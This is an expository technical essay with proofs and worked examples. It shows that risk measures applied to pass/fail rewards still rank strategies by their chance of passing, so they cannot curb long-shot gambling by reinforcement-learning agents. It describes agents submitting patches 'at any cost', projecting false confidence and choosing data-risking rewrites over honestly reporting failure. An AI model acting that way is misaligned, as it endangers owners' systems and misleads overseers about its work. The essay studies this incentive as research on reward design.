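# Why risk measures applied to pass/fail rewards cannot curb gambling

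## Pass/fail rewards, risk measures and long shots

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and reward. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) describes it as the problem of learning to act in an environment that is partly random and only partly known. The system being trained is called the agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Policies are usually partly random, so an agent may handle the same task differently from one attempt to the next. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over all the texts the model could write (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

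A pass/fail reward, or binary reward, is 1 if a grader accepts the result and 0 otherwise. Developers use such rewards widely for reasoning and coding, where the grader can be a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that software must pass.

An agent with a pass/fail reward may take wild chances, because if the careful course of action counts as a failure, any course with some chance of passing earns more on average. Replacing the average reward with one of the usual risk-penalizing criteria from finance and operations research does not prevent this, because a pass/fail reward has only one free quantity, the probability of passing. Showing this, and where risk aversion might help instead, requires a few definitions.

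### What a pass/fail reward pays for

If a strategy earns a reward of 1 with probability p (its success probability) and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* that, for language models trained with a pass/fail grader, maximizing expected reward reduces to maximizing the success probability, averaged over the training questions. Some trainers give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer (*F-GRPO* (2026) lists both as typical). The expected reward is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which ranks strategies in the same order as p.

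Nobody knows p exactly during training, so the procedure works with samples. Lin and colleagues build on a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at one problem, say eight, and the grader marks each one. The procedure subtracts the group's average from every mark. With one pass in eight, the average is 0.125, so the passing attempt gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. An update then makes attempts with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. All seven failures get the same −0.125, regardless of how each would have affected the person who asked for the work.

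A pass/fail reward also gives every passing attempt the same score. Dymetman points out that a policy that always writes the same correct answer earns the same expected reward as one that writes many different correct answers.

In software repair, for example, an agent edits the code, and its final patch earns 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 if it fails any. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. A patch that solves half the problem earns 0, the same as a patch that breaks working features. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the same kind of reward, even for attempts that run out of time, in which case the training system submits the code as it stands.

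People use pass/fail rewards, crude as they are, partly because graded rewards take some care to build. When Xu and colleagues rewarded agents for the share of tests they passed, training collapsed. Most tests in a repository check things that already work, so an agent can collect most of that reward by changing very little. An agent trained with a reweighted version solved 38.3% of the problems in a standard benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 34.6% for pass/fail.

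### Risk aversion, with money

Suppose a person can choose between 40 dollars for certain and a gamble that loses 100 dollars with probability 10%, wins 50 with probability 60% and wins 100 with probability 30%. The gamble's average is −10 + 30 + 30 = 50 dollars. A person who cares only about the average takes the gamble. A risk-averse person would prefer a certain 50 dollars to the gamble, and may well take the 40.

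A risk measure turns the distribution of some quantity, called the outcome variable Z, into a single number that can be used to rank gambles. Here Z is money, but the formulas don't require it to be. Papers differ enough in their sign conventions that *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) has an appendix to specify the definitions. Below, a higher number is better.

**CVaR.** Conditional value at risk at level α is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. Take α = 0.2. The worst fifth of the money gamble consists of the 10% chance of losing 100 and another 10% out of the cases that pay 50. The average over that fifth is (0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 50) / 0.2 = −25 dollars. A certain 40 has a CVaR of 40 at every level, so this criterion picks the 40. For general use there is a formula, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of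 Large Language Models*, give in the form

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)] }.

Here η is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of it. The best threshold for the gamble is 50. Only the loss of 100 falls short of that, by 150, so the average shortfall is 0.1 × 150 = 15. The formula then gives 50 − 15/0.2 = −25, as before.

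Many texts define CVaR more briefly, as the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions, and *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (2023) states it for that case. For the money gamble, however, it gives 28.6 instead of −25, because it includes the whole 60% block of 50-dollar wins. The same error can also occur with a pass/fail reward, which has only two outcomes, so the threshold formula is the safe one to use. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

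**Variance penalty.** This criterion is the mean minus λ times the variance:

E[Z] − λ · Var(Z).

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 50 here. The loss of 100 lies 150 below the mean and contributes 0.1 × 150² = 2,250. The 50-dollar win equals the mean and contributes nothing. The 100-dollar win contributes 0.3 × 50² = 750. The variance is therefore 3,000, and with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 30. The gamble scores 50 − 30 = 20, so the certain 40, which has no variance, scores higher. Any λ above 1/300 gives the same choice. Oddly, a quarter of the penalty comes from the 100-dollar win, which is the best outcome.

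**Exponential utility.** Also known as entropic risk, this criterion is

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βZ)], with β above 0.

The term exp(−βZ) grows quickly as Z falls, so large losses count for far more than their probability alone would warrant. The logarithm then converts the result back into dollars. With β = 0.01, the expectation is 0.1 × e + 0.6 × e^(−0.5) + 0.3 × e^(−1), or about 0.746, and the score is −100 × ln 0.746, or about 29.3 dollars. Someone with this attitude to risk would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 29.3 dollars, so the 40 again scores higher. The criterion approaches the plain average as β approaches 0. It approaches the worst outcome as β grows without bound, which *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) also notes.

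Petrik and Ghavamzadeh trace exponential utility in sequential decision problems to Howard and Matheson in 1972, and variance-based criteria to Sobel in 1982. People who train language models became interested in risk measures more recently, and Liu and colleagues give a good reason for it. If one only controls the average harmfulness of a model's responses, many very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones, whereas CVaR measures the terrible ones directly.

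### Monotone and law-invariant

The argument depends on two properties of risk measures. The first is that the measure is *monotone*, meaning it never scores a gamble lower than another if the gamble does at least as well in every case. For example, if the 50-dollar prize in the money gamble rises to 60 and nothing else changes, a monotone measure cannot give the gamble a lower score.

A risk measure is *law-invariant* if its score depends only on the distribution of the final outcome, not on how or when that outcome was reached. Suppose one bet pays 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 100 dollars if the same coin lands tails. The two bets never both pay, but a law-invariant measure must score them equally because each has a half chance of paying 100 dollars.

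Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, define both properties and observe that most standard risk measures have them, including the mean, the worst case, CVaR and entropic risk. The variance penalty depends only on the distribution, so it is law-invariant, but it is not always monotone. (A large λ can punish a gamble for a bigger prize.)

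Together, law-invariance and monotonicity allow comparisons between unrelated gambles. One distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every level, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that level. If the outcomes of each gamble are then sorted from worst to best, the dominating gamble is at least as good at every position. Law-invariance means that sorting the outcomes doesn't change either gamble's score, so by monotonicity the dominating gamble can't score lower.

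### What counts as a long shot

An agent that maximizes p never prefers a low chance of success to a high one, so its gambling can't be defined as that preference. If one method passes 60% of the time and another passes 30% of the time, the agent uses the first, which isn't reckless.

The behaviour people worry about is the long shot, or gamble, in which an agent chooses a strategy with a small chance of passing over a cautious one that people would prefer but that the grader counts as a failure. The cautious act might be to admit defeat, to ask for help, or to leave a system as it was. Its probability of passing is 0, so a long shot with a 5% chance is the better option by the grader's marks. The long shot is reckless only because of consequences that the marks do not record.

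In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a software agent using a pass/fail reward with a penalty for overlong attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's first-attempt success on a standard benchmark from about 20% to 39%. They write that the success-based reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost" and to appear confident even where a solution is unlikely, and that agents in real use need to recognize when to abstain. They did not test this observation with an experiment, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic of p.

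### A repair job

Suppose an agent has a broken program to repair and has found no sound way to do it. It can hand the program back and say that it is still broken, or it can try a sweeping rewrite. The rewrite will probably achieve nothing, but it has a small chance of working and a smaller chance of corrupting the owner's data. The value of each result to the owner is in arbitrary units.

| Option | Result | Probability | Grader's mark | Value to the owner |
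|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest return | Program still broken, owner knows it | 100% | Fail | 2 |
| Rewrite | Program works | 5% | Pass | 100 |
| Rewrite | Harmless failure | 94% | Fail | 0 |
| Rewrite | Data corrupted | 1% | Fail | −200 |

The honest return is worth a little because the owner knows where things stand and can look for help elsewhere. If the owner is cautious and prefers this to risking the data, the rewrite is a long shot in the sense just defined.

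Suppose the developer uses CVaR to make the agent risk-averse. CVaR needs an outcome variable, and the table has two candidates. The column of marks contains only passes and fails, and the corrupted data and the honest return have the same mark. The column of values has four different entries, the lowest of which is −200.

Existing proposals differ on this choice. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to a graded score, which combines a learned model of human preferences with a term that keeps the trained system close to its starting point. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from pass/fail marks in *RiskPO*. They concede that the binary feedback on a single question carries very little information about a distribution, so they add up the marks on several questions and measure risk on the total. A developer could also measure risk on something else, such as the money or computing time the agent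 has left.

How risk-averse to make the agent is therefore the second thing to settle. Which outcome variable should the risk measure take as its input?

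## Why risk measures rank pass/fail strategies by their chance of success

The grader's marks are the obvious thing to feed into a risk measure, because the training system already collects them. Unfortunately, a risk measure that looks only at marks ranks strategies by their chance of passing, just as expected reward does. Extra risk aversion can at most turn a preference into a tie. Three premises are enough to show this:

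1. The outcome variable is a pass/fail reward R, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. The risk measure is law-invariant.
3. The risk measure is monotone.

A strategy's score is therefore h(p), where p is its chance of success and h is some non-decreasing function, so a strategy with a lower p can never score above one with a higher p.

### The proof

The first two premises imply that a strategy's score depends only on p, so we can write it as h(p). This is because p determines the whole distribution of R, and a law-invariant measure depends only on that distribution.

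We still have to show that h never falls as p rises. Suppose strategy A passes 5% of the time and strategy B passes 60% of the time. A may sometimes pass where B fails, and then monotonicity doesn't apply directly, because neither strategy does at least as well as the other in every case.

So we replace each strategy with a stand-in. Draw a single random number U, uniformly between 0 and 1. A's stand-in passes if U is at most 0.05, and B's stand-in passes if U is at most 0.6. If U is 0.03, both pass. If U is 0.4, only B's passes, and if U is 0.8, neither does. No value of U lets A's stand-in pass while B's fails, so by monotonicity B's stand-in scores at least as high. But each stand-in has the same distribution as the strategy it replaces, so by law-invariance it also has the same score. Hence h(0.05) ≤ h(0.6), and the same construction works for any other pair of probabilities. (Probabilists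 call this trick a coupling.)

The proof holds whether or not the measure is risk-averse, but it requires premises 2 and 3, which some criteria violate. A heavy variance penalty isn't monotone, and a measure reapplied at every step of a task isn't law-invariant.

The result is a special case of the rule that law-invariant, monotone measures respect first-order stochastic dominance. *A theory for combinations of risk measures* (2018) lists this rule among well-known results. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) has a version for risk measures in finance, and *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) has one for preferences.

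When rewards are in money, risk measures that respect dominance can still reflect different attitudes to risk. Compare the certain 40 dollars with the gamble that loses 100, wins 50 or wins 100. The gamble has the better chance of exceeding 40 dollars (90% against none), while the certain payment has the better chance of exceeding zero (100% against 90%). Neither dominates, so two sensible risk measures can rank them differently. This can't happen with pass/fail marks. The chance of exceeding any level from 0 up to but not including 1 is p, so of two strategies with different p, the one with the higher p always dominates. Every measure that respects dominance must follow that order.

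The result covers most standard risk measures, since they are law-invariant and monotone. In reinforcement learning, *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) includes monotonicity in its definition of a risk measure.

### What h looks like

**Expected utility.** A strategy that passes with probability p has expected utility (1 − p)·u(0) + p·u(1), which rearranges to

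h(p) = u(0) + p·(u(1) − u(0)).

This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards for anyone who would rather pass than fail.

**Exponential utility.** Here E[exp(−βR)] = (1 − p) + p·e^(−β) = 1 − p(1 − e^(−β)), so

h(p) = −(1/β) · ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))).

As p rises, the quantity inside the logarithm shrinks, and the minus sign in front turns that into a rising score.

**CVaR.** We can put the two outcomes into the threshold formula. For a threshold η between 0 and 1, only failures fall short, each by η, so the average shortfall is (1 − p)η. The expression to maximize is η − (1 − p)η/α, or η·(1 − (1 − p)/α), and thresholds outside that range never do better. If failures make up more than a fraction α of cases, the bracket is negative and the best threshold is 0. If they make up less, the best threshold is 1. Therefore

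h(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) defines CVaR as the average of the quantiles at levels below α, which gives the same formula. The shorter definition, the mean of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile, gives the wrong value here, as it did for the money gamble. For a strategy that passes 97% of the time, it gives a 5% CVaR of 0.97 instead of 1 − 0.03/0.05 = 0.4.

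**Distortion measures.** These replace the probability of exceeding each level with g of that probability, where g is a non-decreasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. For an outcome that is never negative, the score is the integral of g(P(Z > x)) over all levels x from 0 upwards. For a pass/fail reward, P(R > x) is p for x from 0 up to 1 and zero beyond that, so

h(p) = g(p).

A risk-averse g lies below the diagonal, as g(p) = p² does. CVaR belongs to this family, and so does the average of the quantiles between two levels a and b, from which Ren and colleagues build their objective. On a single question that average is 0 until p passes 1 − b, then climbs in a straight line, and stays at 1 from p = 1 − a onwards. (Their formula for its gradient assumes a reward distribution with a density, which the marks on a single question don't have.)

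### Why two outcomes leave no room for curvature

In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person's utility function bends so that going from 0 to 50 dollars adds more utility than going from 50 to 100. A certain 50 dollars is therefore worth more to them than an even chance of 0 or 100. We need at least three points to see whether a function bends, and a pass/fail reward gives us only two.

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days was warmer. We can therefore rescale the utility function of anyone who prefers passing to failing so that a fail is worth 0 and a pass is worth 1. Expected utility is then p, the chance of passing, so a nervous person and a daredevil who both prefer passing will rank pass/fail strategies the same way.

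Raising the penalty for a fail still leaves the rewrite ahead of handing back the broken program, because handing it back is also a fail. If a fail scores −1,000 and a pass scores 1, handing the program back gets −1,000, while the rewrite averages about −950.

Risk-seeking measures also rank pass/fail strategies by their chance of success. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential utility with the sign reversed, so that high rewards count for more, to encourage a model to explore. On a pass/fail reward, this measure becomes (1/β) · ln(1 + p(e^β − 1)), which also rises with p, the chance of passing. At β = 5, it gives 0.425 for a 5% chance of passing, while the risk-averse version gives 0.0102. Both give 0 when there is no chance of passing.

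The choice of criterion does affect how fast an agent learns. On a single question, the gradient of h(p) is the gradient of p multiplied by the slope of h, so every smooth, strictly increasing h gives a gradient in the same direction but of a different size. For risk-averse exponential utility with β = 5, the slope near p = 1 is e⁵, or about 148, times the slope near p = 0. The risk-seeking version is steepest near p = 0, on questions the model almost never gets right. When a developer averages over many questions, the slope determines how much weight each question's gradient gets. *CurveRL* (2026), which also works with the exponential family, argues that no utility criterion is preferable in itself, only for a specific design objective.

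### The repair job, scored on marks

In the repair example, the honest return always gets a mark of 0, while the rewrite has a 5% chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets 0. For comparison, the last column of the table adds a sound fix that passes 97% of the time, an option the agent in the example doesn't have.

| Criterion applied to the marks | Honest return (p = 0) | Rewrite (p = 0.05) | Sound fix (p = 0.97) |
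|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Exponential utility, β = 5 | 0 | 0.0102 | 0.66 |
| Distortion with g(p) = p² | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.94 |
| CVaR at the 5% level | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The honest return does not rank above the rewrite in any row of the table. If the chance of corrupting the data rose from 1% to 50%, and the chance of a harmless failure fell by the same amount, every number in the table would stay the same.

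Exponential utility scores the gamble about four fifths below its expected reward. An agent with this criterion would give up the rewrite for a sure reward of 0.02 if one were available. But the honest return gives a sure reward of 0, and the rewrite's score stays above 0 however large β becomes (for large β it is roughly 0.051/β).

In the CVaR row, the honest return ties with the rewrite, but the tie is not a sign of caution. With α = 0.05, every strategy that passes 95% of the time or less scores 0, including a competent repair that passes 90% of the time. The choice among them then depends on something outside the risk measure. If the developer adds a little expected reward as a tie-breaker, the rewrite wins again. A small penalty for effort would favour the honest return, but the agent would also reject the competent repair if the repair takes more effort.

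No choice of α makes the agent prefer the honest return. When α is 0.95 or below, the rewrite and the honest return both have a CVaR of 0, so they tie. When α is above 0.95, the rewrite's CVaR is positive and the agent prefers it. At α = 0.96, for example, the rewrite's CVaR is 1 − 0.95/0.96, or about 0.01.

### What the flat stretch does to training

CVaR's long flat stretch at 0 also causes trouble in training. The standard method samples a batch of attempts, learns only from those at or below the batch's α-quantile, and weights each one by its return minus that quantile.

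Suppose the batch has 400 attempts and α is 0.05. If 20 or more of them fail, the 5% quantile is 0. Each failure then has a weight of 0 − 0 = 0, and the method leaves out the passes, so the update is zero. An average-reward method such as GRPO would still learn from the same batch if it contained at least one pass.

Greenberg et al. (2022) call this kind of flat bottom a *tail barrier* in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy has a β-tail barrier if all quantiles of its return up to level β are equal. Here β is a fraction of cases and is unrelated to exponential utility. With a pass/fail reward, a policy that passes with probability p has a tail barrier at level 1 − p. They point out that any discrete reward is prone to such barriers, and that earlier analyses often missed them by assuming continuous rewards.

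If the barrier is wider than α, training is very unlikely to get past it. Greenberg and colleagues prove that over n training steps with batches of N attempts, the probability of escape is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²).

At each step, the update is non-zero only if at least a fraction 1 − α of the batch lands above the barrier, but the expected fraction is only 1 − β. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation, limits the chance of reaching 1 − α to e^(−2N(β − α)²). If the batch falls short, the update is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the next step has the same small chance. Adding these chances over n steps multiplies the bound by n.

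Their example has α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million steps. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, and the bound comes to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which they give as below 10⁻⁷. For a pass/fail reward, β = 0.25 describes an agent that already passes 75% of the time, so the problem isn't limited to weak agents. Such an agent averages 300 passes per batch and needs more than 380 to learn anything. Larger batches make the problem worse, because N is in the exponent.

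An agent on the plateau keeps the habits it arrived with. If earlier training taught it to try rewrites, applying CVaR to the marks won't change that. With 400 attempts and α = 0.05, the agent gets a training signal only when the batch contains between 1 and 19 failures. The quantile is then 1, each failure gets a weight of −1, and the update makes those attempts less likely. This doesn't encourage caution, because an honest return counts as a failure and is discouraged too.

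Greenberg and colleagues propose a remedy they call soft risk. Training starts at α = 1, which is plain expected reward, and gradually lowers α to its target (over the first 80% of training in their experiments), so that the agent can learn from successes before the criterion narrows to the worst cases. They also sample difficult conditions more often so that the agent stays risk-averse. In the repair job, though, soft risk would begin by rewarding the rewrite. With a final α of 0.05, α drops below 0.95 about 4% of the way through training. From then on, a success probability of 5% or less is on the plateau, and the agent is left with what it had already learned.

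Two papers from 2026 address the training problem in other ways. In one, Luo and Delage add a second term to the objective, the average of the quantiles below α. This average equals CVaR by definition, so the objective stays the same, but the new term allows a training method that learns from every attempt in the batch. In a small maze where plain CVaR training failed because of a flat left tail, their method quickly settled on the risk-averse route. They leave open whether it converges from an arbitrary starting point.

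*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older method that keeps a running total of the reward and delivers the whole CVaR signal at the end. The paper spreads that signal over the steps without changing what the agent is maximizing. If z is the running total (measured from the threshold) and r is the reward at the current step, the new step reward is z₋ − (r + z)₋, where x₋ means the amount by which x falls below zero. This helps when an environment gives rewards along the way. A pass/fail reward usually arrives only at the end, so r is 0 at every earlier step and the new step reward is z₋ − z₋ = 0, which leaves no signal to spread over those steps.

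These methods can be useful if a reliable strategy exists and ordinary CVaR training overlooks it. If the agent had the 97% fix but rarely tried it, a better optimizer might find it. In the actual repair job, the best available chance of success is 5%, so at α = 0.05 every option has the same CVaR and a better optimizer has no higher value to find.

### Judging the chance of passing

Pass/fail marks also depend a good deal on luck, which might seem to be the real problem. The one rewrite in twenty that works gets full marks, although the decision behind it was no better than in the other nineteen. Suppose a judge instead scores each attempt before the tests run, awarding Q, the probability that it will pass. If the judge's estimates are correct, every rewrite gets 0.05.

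This removes the luck, but the average of Q over all attempts is still p, because averaging correct conditional probabilities gives back the overall probability. The expected reward is still 0.05 for the rewrite and 0 for the honest return, so the agent still prefers the rewrite.

The change makes training less noisy. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) does something similar for language models. The method uses the probability that the model would give the reference answer after the reasoning it has written, instead of sampling a final answer and checking it. The paper proves that the resulting gradient estimate has a variance no greater than that of the sampled version. For the rewrite, the variance of the reward drops from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to zero.

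A graded score can also be replaced with a pass/fail label without changing the expected objective. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) does this by taking a score between 0 and 1 and assigning a pass with that probability. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore has no reason to behave differently under the two schemes.

The theorem doesn't cover risk measures applied to Q, because Q can take many values. A plan that always has a 40% chance of passing has a CVaR of 0.4. A strategy that leads to a certain pass half the time and a certain fail the other half has a higher overall chance, 50%, but its CVaR at the 5% level is 0. Risk aversion about Q can therefore favour steady chances over uneven ones. It still can't favour the honest return, which always gets Q = 0, the lowest possible value. CVaR no longer even ties the honest return with the rewrite, which ranks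 higher because it now earns a constant 0.05 and so has a CVaR of 0.05 at every level.

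## When heavy variance penalties and step-by-step risk measures break the rule

The proof doesn't cover heavy variance penalties, which aren't monotone, or most measures that apply risk aversion again at each step, which aren't law-invariant. Both can rank a strategy above one that is more likely to pass. A heavy variance penalty can even make the agent hand back the broken program, but only because a certain failure has zero variance.

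### Heavy variance penalties

A pass/fail reward has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the variance penalty gives

h(p) = p − λp(1 − p).

For small p, the variance is almost equal to p. A slim chance of passing therefore adds p to the mean and about λp to the penalty, which is a net loss if λ is above 1. If λ is at most 1, h always rises with p, so the measure ranks strategies by p as usual. If λ is larger, h falls until p = (λ − 1)/(2λ), then rises and returns to zero at p = 1 − 1/λ. Certain failure has no variance and scores 0, so it beats every strategy with a success probability strictly between 0 and 1 − 1/λ.

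With λ = 2, certain failure scores higher than any gamble with a success probability below 50%. The rewrite with a 5% chance of success scores 0.05 − 2 × 0.0475 = −0.045, while honestly handing the program back scores 0, so the agent hands it back.

The limit of 1 on λ depends on the reward values. With rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the mean rises twice as fast with p but the variance is four times as large, so the limit drops to 1/2.

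Some criteria subtract λ times the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), instead of the variance. No positive λ is safe in this version, because a strategy that is certain to fail scores higher than any strategy whose success probability is between 0 and λ²/(1 + λ²). This happens because the standard deviation is about √p when p is small, which is far larger than p. For example, a strategy with one chance in 10,000 of passing has a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundred times its mean.

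| Chance of passing | Variance penalty, λ = 2 | Standard-deviation penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.045 | −0.059 |
| 20% | −0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.08 | 0.155 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.355 |
| 97% | 0.912 | 0.885 |

These methods could serve as a rule for when to give up, but they don't ensure that the agent gives up honestly. A developer who wants the agent to attempt a repair only when it has at least a 20% chance of passing can set λ = 1.25 in the variance penalty. The agent will then prefer certain failure to any attempt with a lower chance. But deleting the program or deliberately corrupting the owner's data also fails for certain. Both score 0, the same as the honest return, so the agent has no reason to choose the honest return unless the grader gives it a separate score.

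The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a failed attempt does damage. Suppose the agent could try a patch on a spare copy of the program, with a 40% chance of passing and no risk to the data. With λ = 2, the patch scores −0.08, so the agent doesn't try it. A rewrite with a 60% chance of passing and a 40% chance of corrupting the data scores 0.12, so the agent tries it. By the owner's values in the repair example, the patch is worth 40 on average and the rewrite is worth −20.

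If the agent must submit something and all its options are unlikely to pass, it may choose a less likely one over a more likely one. At λ = 2, it prefers a 5% chance of passing to any chance between 5% and 45%, such as 40%.

Training would make this worse, because at λ = 2 the slope of h is negative whenever p is below 0.25. It would push an agent that passes a task 30% of the time towards passing more often, but push one that passes 20% of the time towards never passing. The penalty would therefore train a weak agent to fail at tasks it was just starting to learn.

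### The same problem in finance

Investors commonly judge portfolios by mean and variance, a method Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s, and it has the same defect. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, review an objection the insurance theorist Karl Borch raised in 1969 and illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or loses 5 with equal probability. Ticket B pays 45 or loses 5, also with equal probability. B is plainly better, but its variance is 625 against A's 225, while its mean is 20 against A's 10. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean therefore ranks A above B whenever λ exceeds 0.025.

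Borch concluded that a rational investor can't have indifference curves over mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far. They read his argument as showing only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between *all* pairs of gambles with two given means and variances, because some of those pairs will look like A and B.

David Baron answered Borch in 1977 by pointing to quadratic utility, u(x) = 2ax − x². Its expected value depends only on the mean and variance, so someone who maximizes it is following ordinary expected utility theory. But this utility peaks at x = a and then declines, and with a pass/fail reward its expected value is just (2a − 1)p. If a is above 1/2, the agent ranks strategies by p. If a is below 1/2, it ranks them in exactly the reverse order and would turn down even a certain pass. Neither gives an agent that avoids long shots and still wants to succeed.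 (A penalty with a fixed λ behaves differently because quadratic utility also subtracts the square of the mean.)

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) propose a better-known fix in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*. They consider mean-variance preferences "not economically meaningful" where they are not monotone. Their replacement matches the original preferences where those are monotone and is the closest monotone approximation elsewhere.

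For a pass/fail reward, we can compute the repaired score by letting the agent throw away part of the prize whenever that raises the score. If a pass pays m instead of 1, the variance-penalized score is mp − λm²p(1 − p). The best m is the smaller of 1 and 1/(2λ(1 − p)). For the rewrite at λ = 2, the agent would keep about 0.26 of the prize and score 0.0066. That is above 0, so the repaired measure again ranks the rewrite above the honest return.

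Throwing away money to look less risky has a counterpart in real portfolios. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Allocation*, works out when an investor can improve the mean-variance efficiency of a portfolio by setting some of its money aside.

### Measuring risk at every step

The risk measures so far look once at the distribution of the final outcome, which makes them *static*. A *nested* risk measure works backwards from the end, applying a one-step measure at each step to the value of the next. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) defines it by this recursion. If V_t is the value after step t, given everything that has happened so far, then for a reward that arrives only at the end,

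V_T = R, and V_t = ρ(V_{t+1}) at each earlier step.

Here ρ is the one-step risk measure, such as CVaR. *Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin) uses a more general version that also adds up the costs at each step and discounts later ones.

A strategy that must pass two independent draws, each with a 90% chance, succeeds with probability 0.81. Applying CVaR at level 0.6 at each step gives the second draw a value of 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.833 if the first succeeds, and 0 if the first fails. At the start, the strategy therefore offers 0.833 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Shrinking all outcomes by some factor shrinks CVaR by the same factor, so the nested value is 0.833 × 0.833 = 0.694. A single draw with an 81% chance of passing has a CVaR of only 0.683.

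| Strategy | Chance of passing | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw of 0.81 | 81% | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Two draws of 0.9, both must succeed | 81% | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| One draw of 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Two draws of 0.5, both must succeed | 25% | 0 | 0.028 |
| One draw of 0.4 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| One draw of 0.7 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two draws of 0.5, one success is enough | 75% | 0.583 | 0.306 |

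The nested column breaks the rule. It ranks a 25% chance in two stages above a 40% chance in one stage, and a 70% chance in one stage above a 75% chance that relies on a second attempt. But these reversals only reflect when the uncertainty resolves. The owner of the broken program has no reason to care whether a repair fails at the first stage or the second, and the measure doesn't account for whether a failure damages anything.

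Nesting also isn't reliably more cautious. It raised the score where both draws had to succeed and lowered it where one success was enough. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) argue that, in general, repeating a measure is neither always stricter nor always laxer than applying it once. They add that the repeated measure has no immediate relation to the original and is hard to interpret.

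With graded losses, nesting can be very conservative. In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), nested CVaR at level 0.1 prefers a sure loss of 4 to an alternative with only an extremely remote chance of losing 5. This caution can't carry over to the repair job, because a pass/fail reward is never below 0. If the one-step measure is monotone and gives a sure 0 a score of 0, the value at every step is at least 0, so nothing can rank below the honest return, which scores 0.

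Nesting sometimes removes even the tie. As a single draw, the 5% rewrite has a CVaR of 0 at level 0.6, the same as the honest return. Suppose instead that the rewrite must pass four stages, each with probability 0.473. The overall chance is still 5%, but the nested value is about 0.0002, so the agent prefers the rewrite. As the risk is divided into more and smaller stages, the nested value approaches p^(1/α), or about 0.0068 for the rewrite. This limit rises with p, so when uncertainty resolves in many small, even steps, the agent again ranks strategies by their chance of passing.

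Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a nested measure can be applied at many steps. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply risk aversion at each token to keep a model close to its starting point while it learns from people's preferences between responses. They note that nested measures are complex and hard to compute because they are not law-invariant. They report a better balance between performance and drift from the starting model, but that goal differs from discouraging long shots under a pass/fail grader.

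### Why exponential utility is the exception

The main reason for nesting is *time consistency*. Someone who will prefer A to B tomorrow, whatever happens in the meantime, should prefer A to B today. Iancu and colleagues point out that a static measure can violate this when reapplied at each date.

Static CVaR also makes planning difficult. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* examines a popular algorithm that breaks the problem into steps by tracking a changing risk level. In a two-state example with α = 0.5, the best CVaR any policy can achieve is 0, but the algorithm's formula gives 4. Using a finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error.

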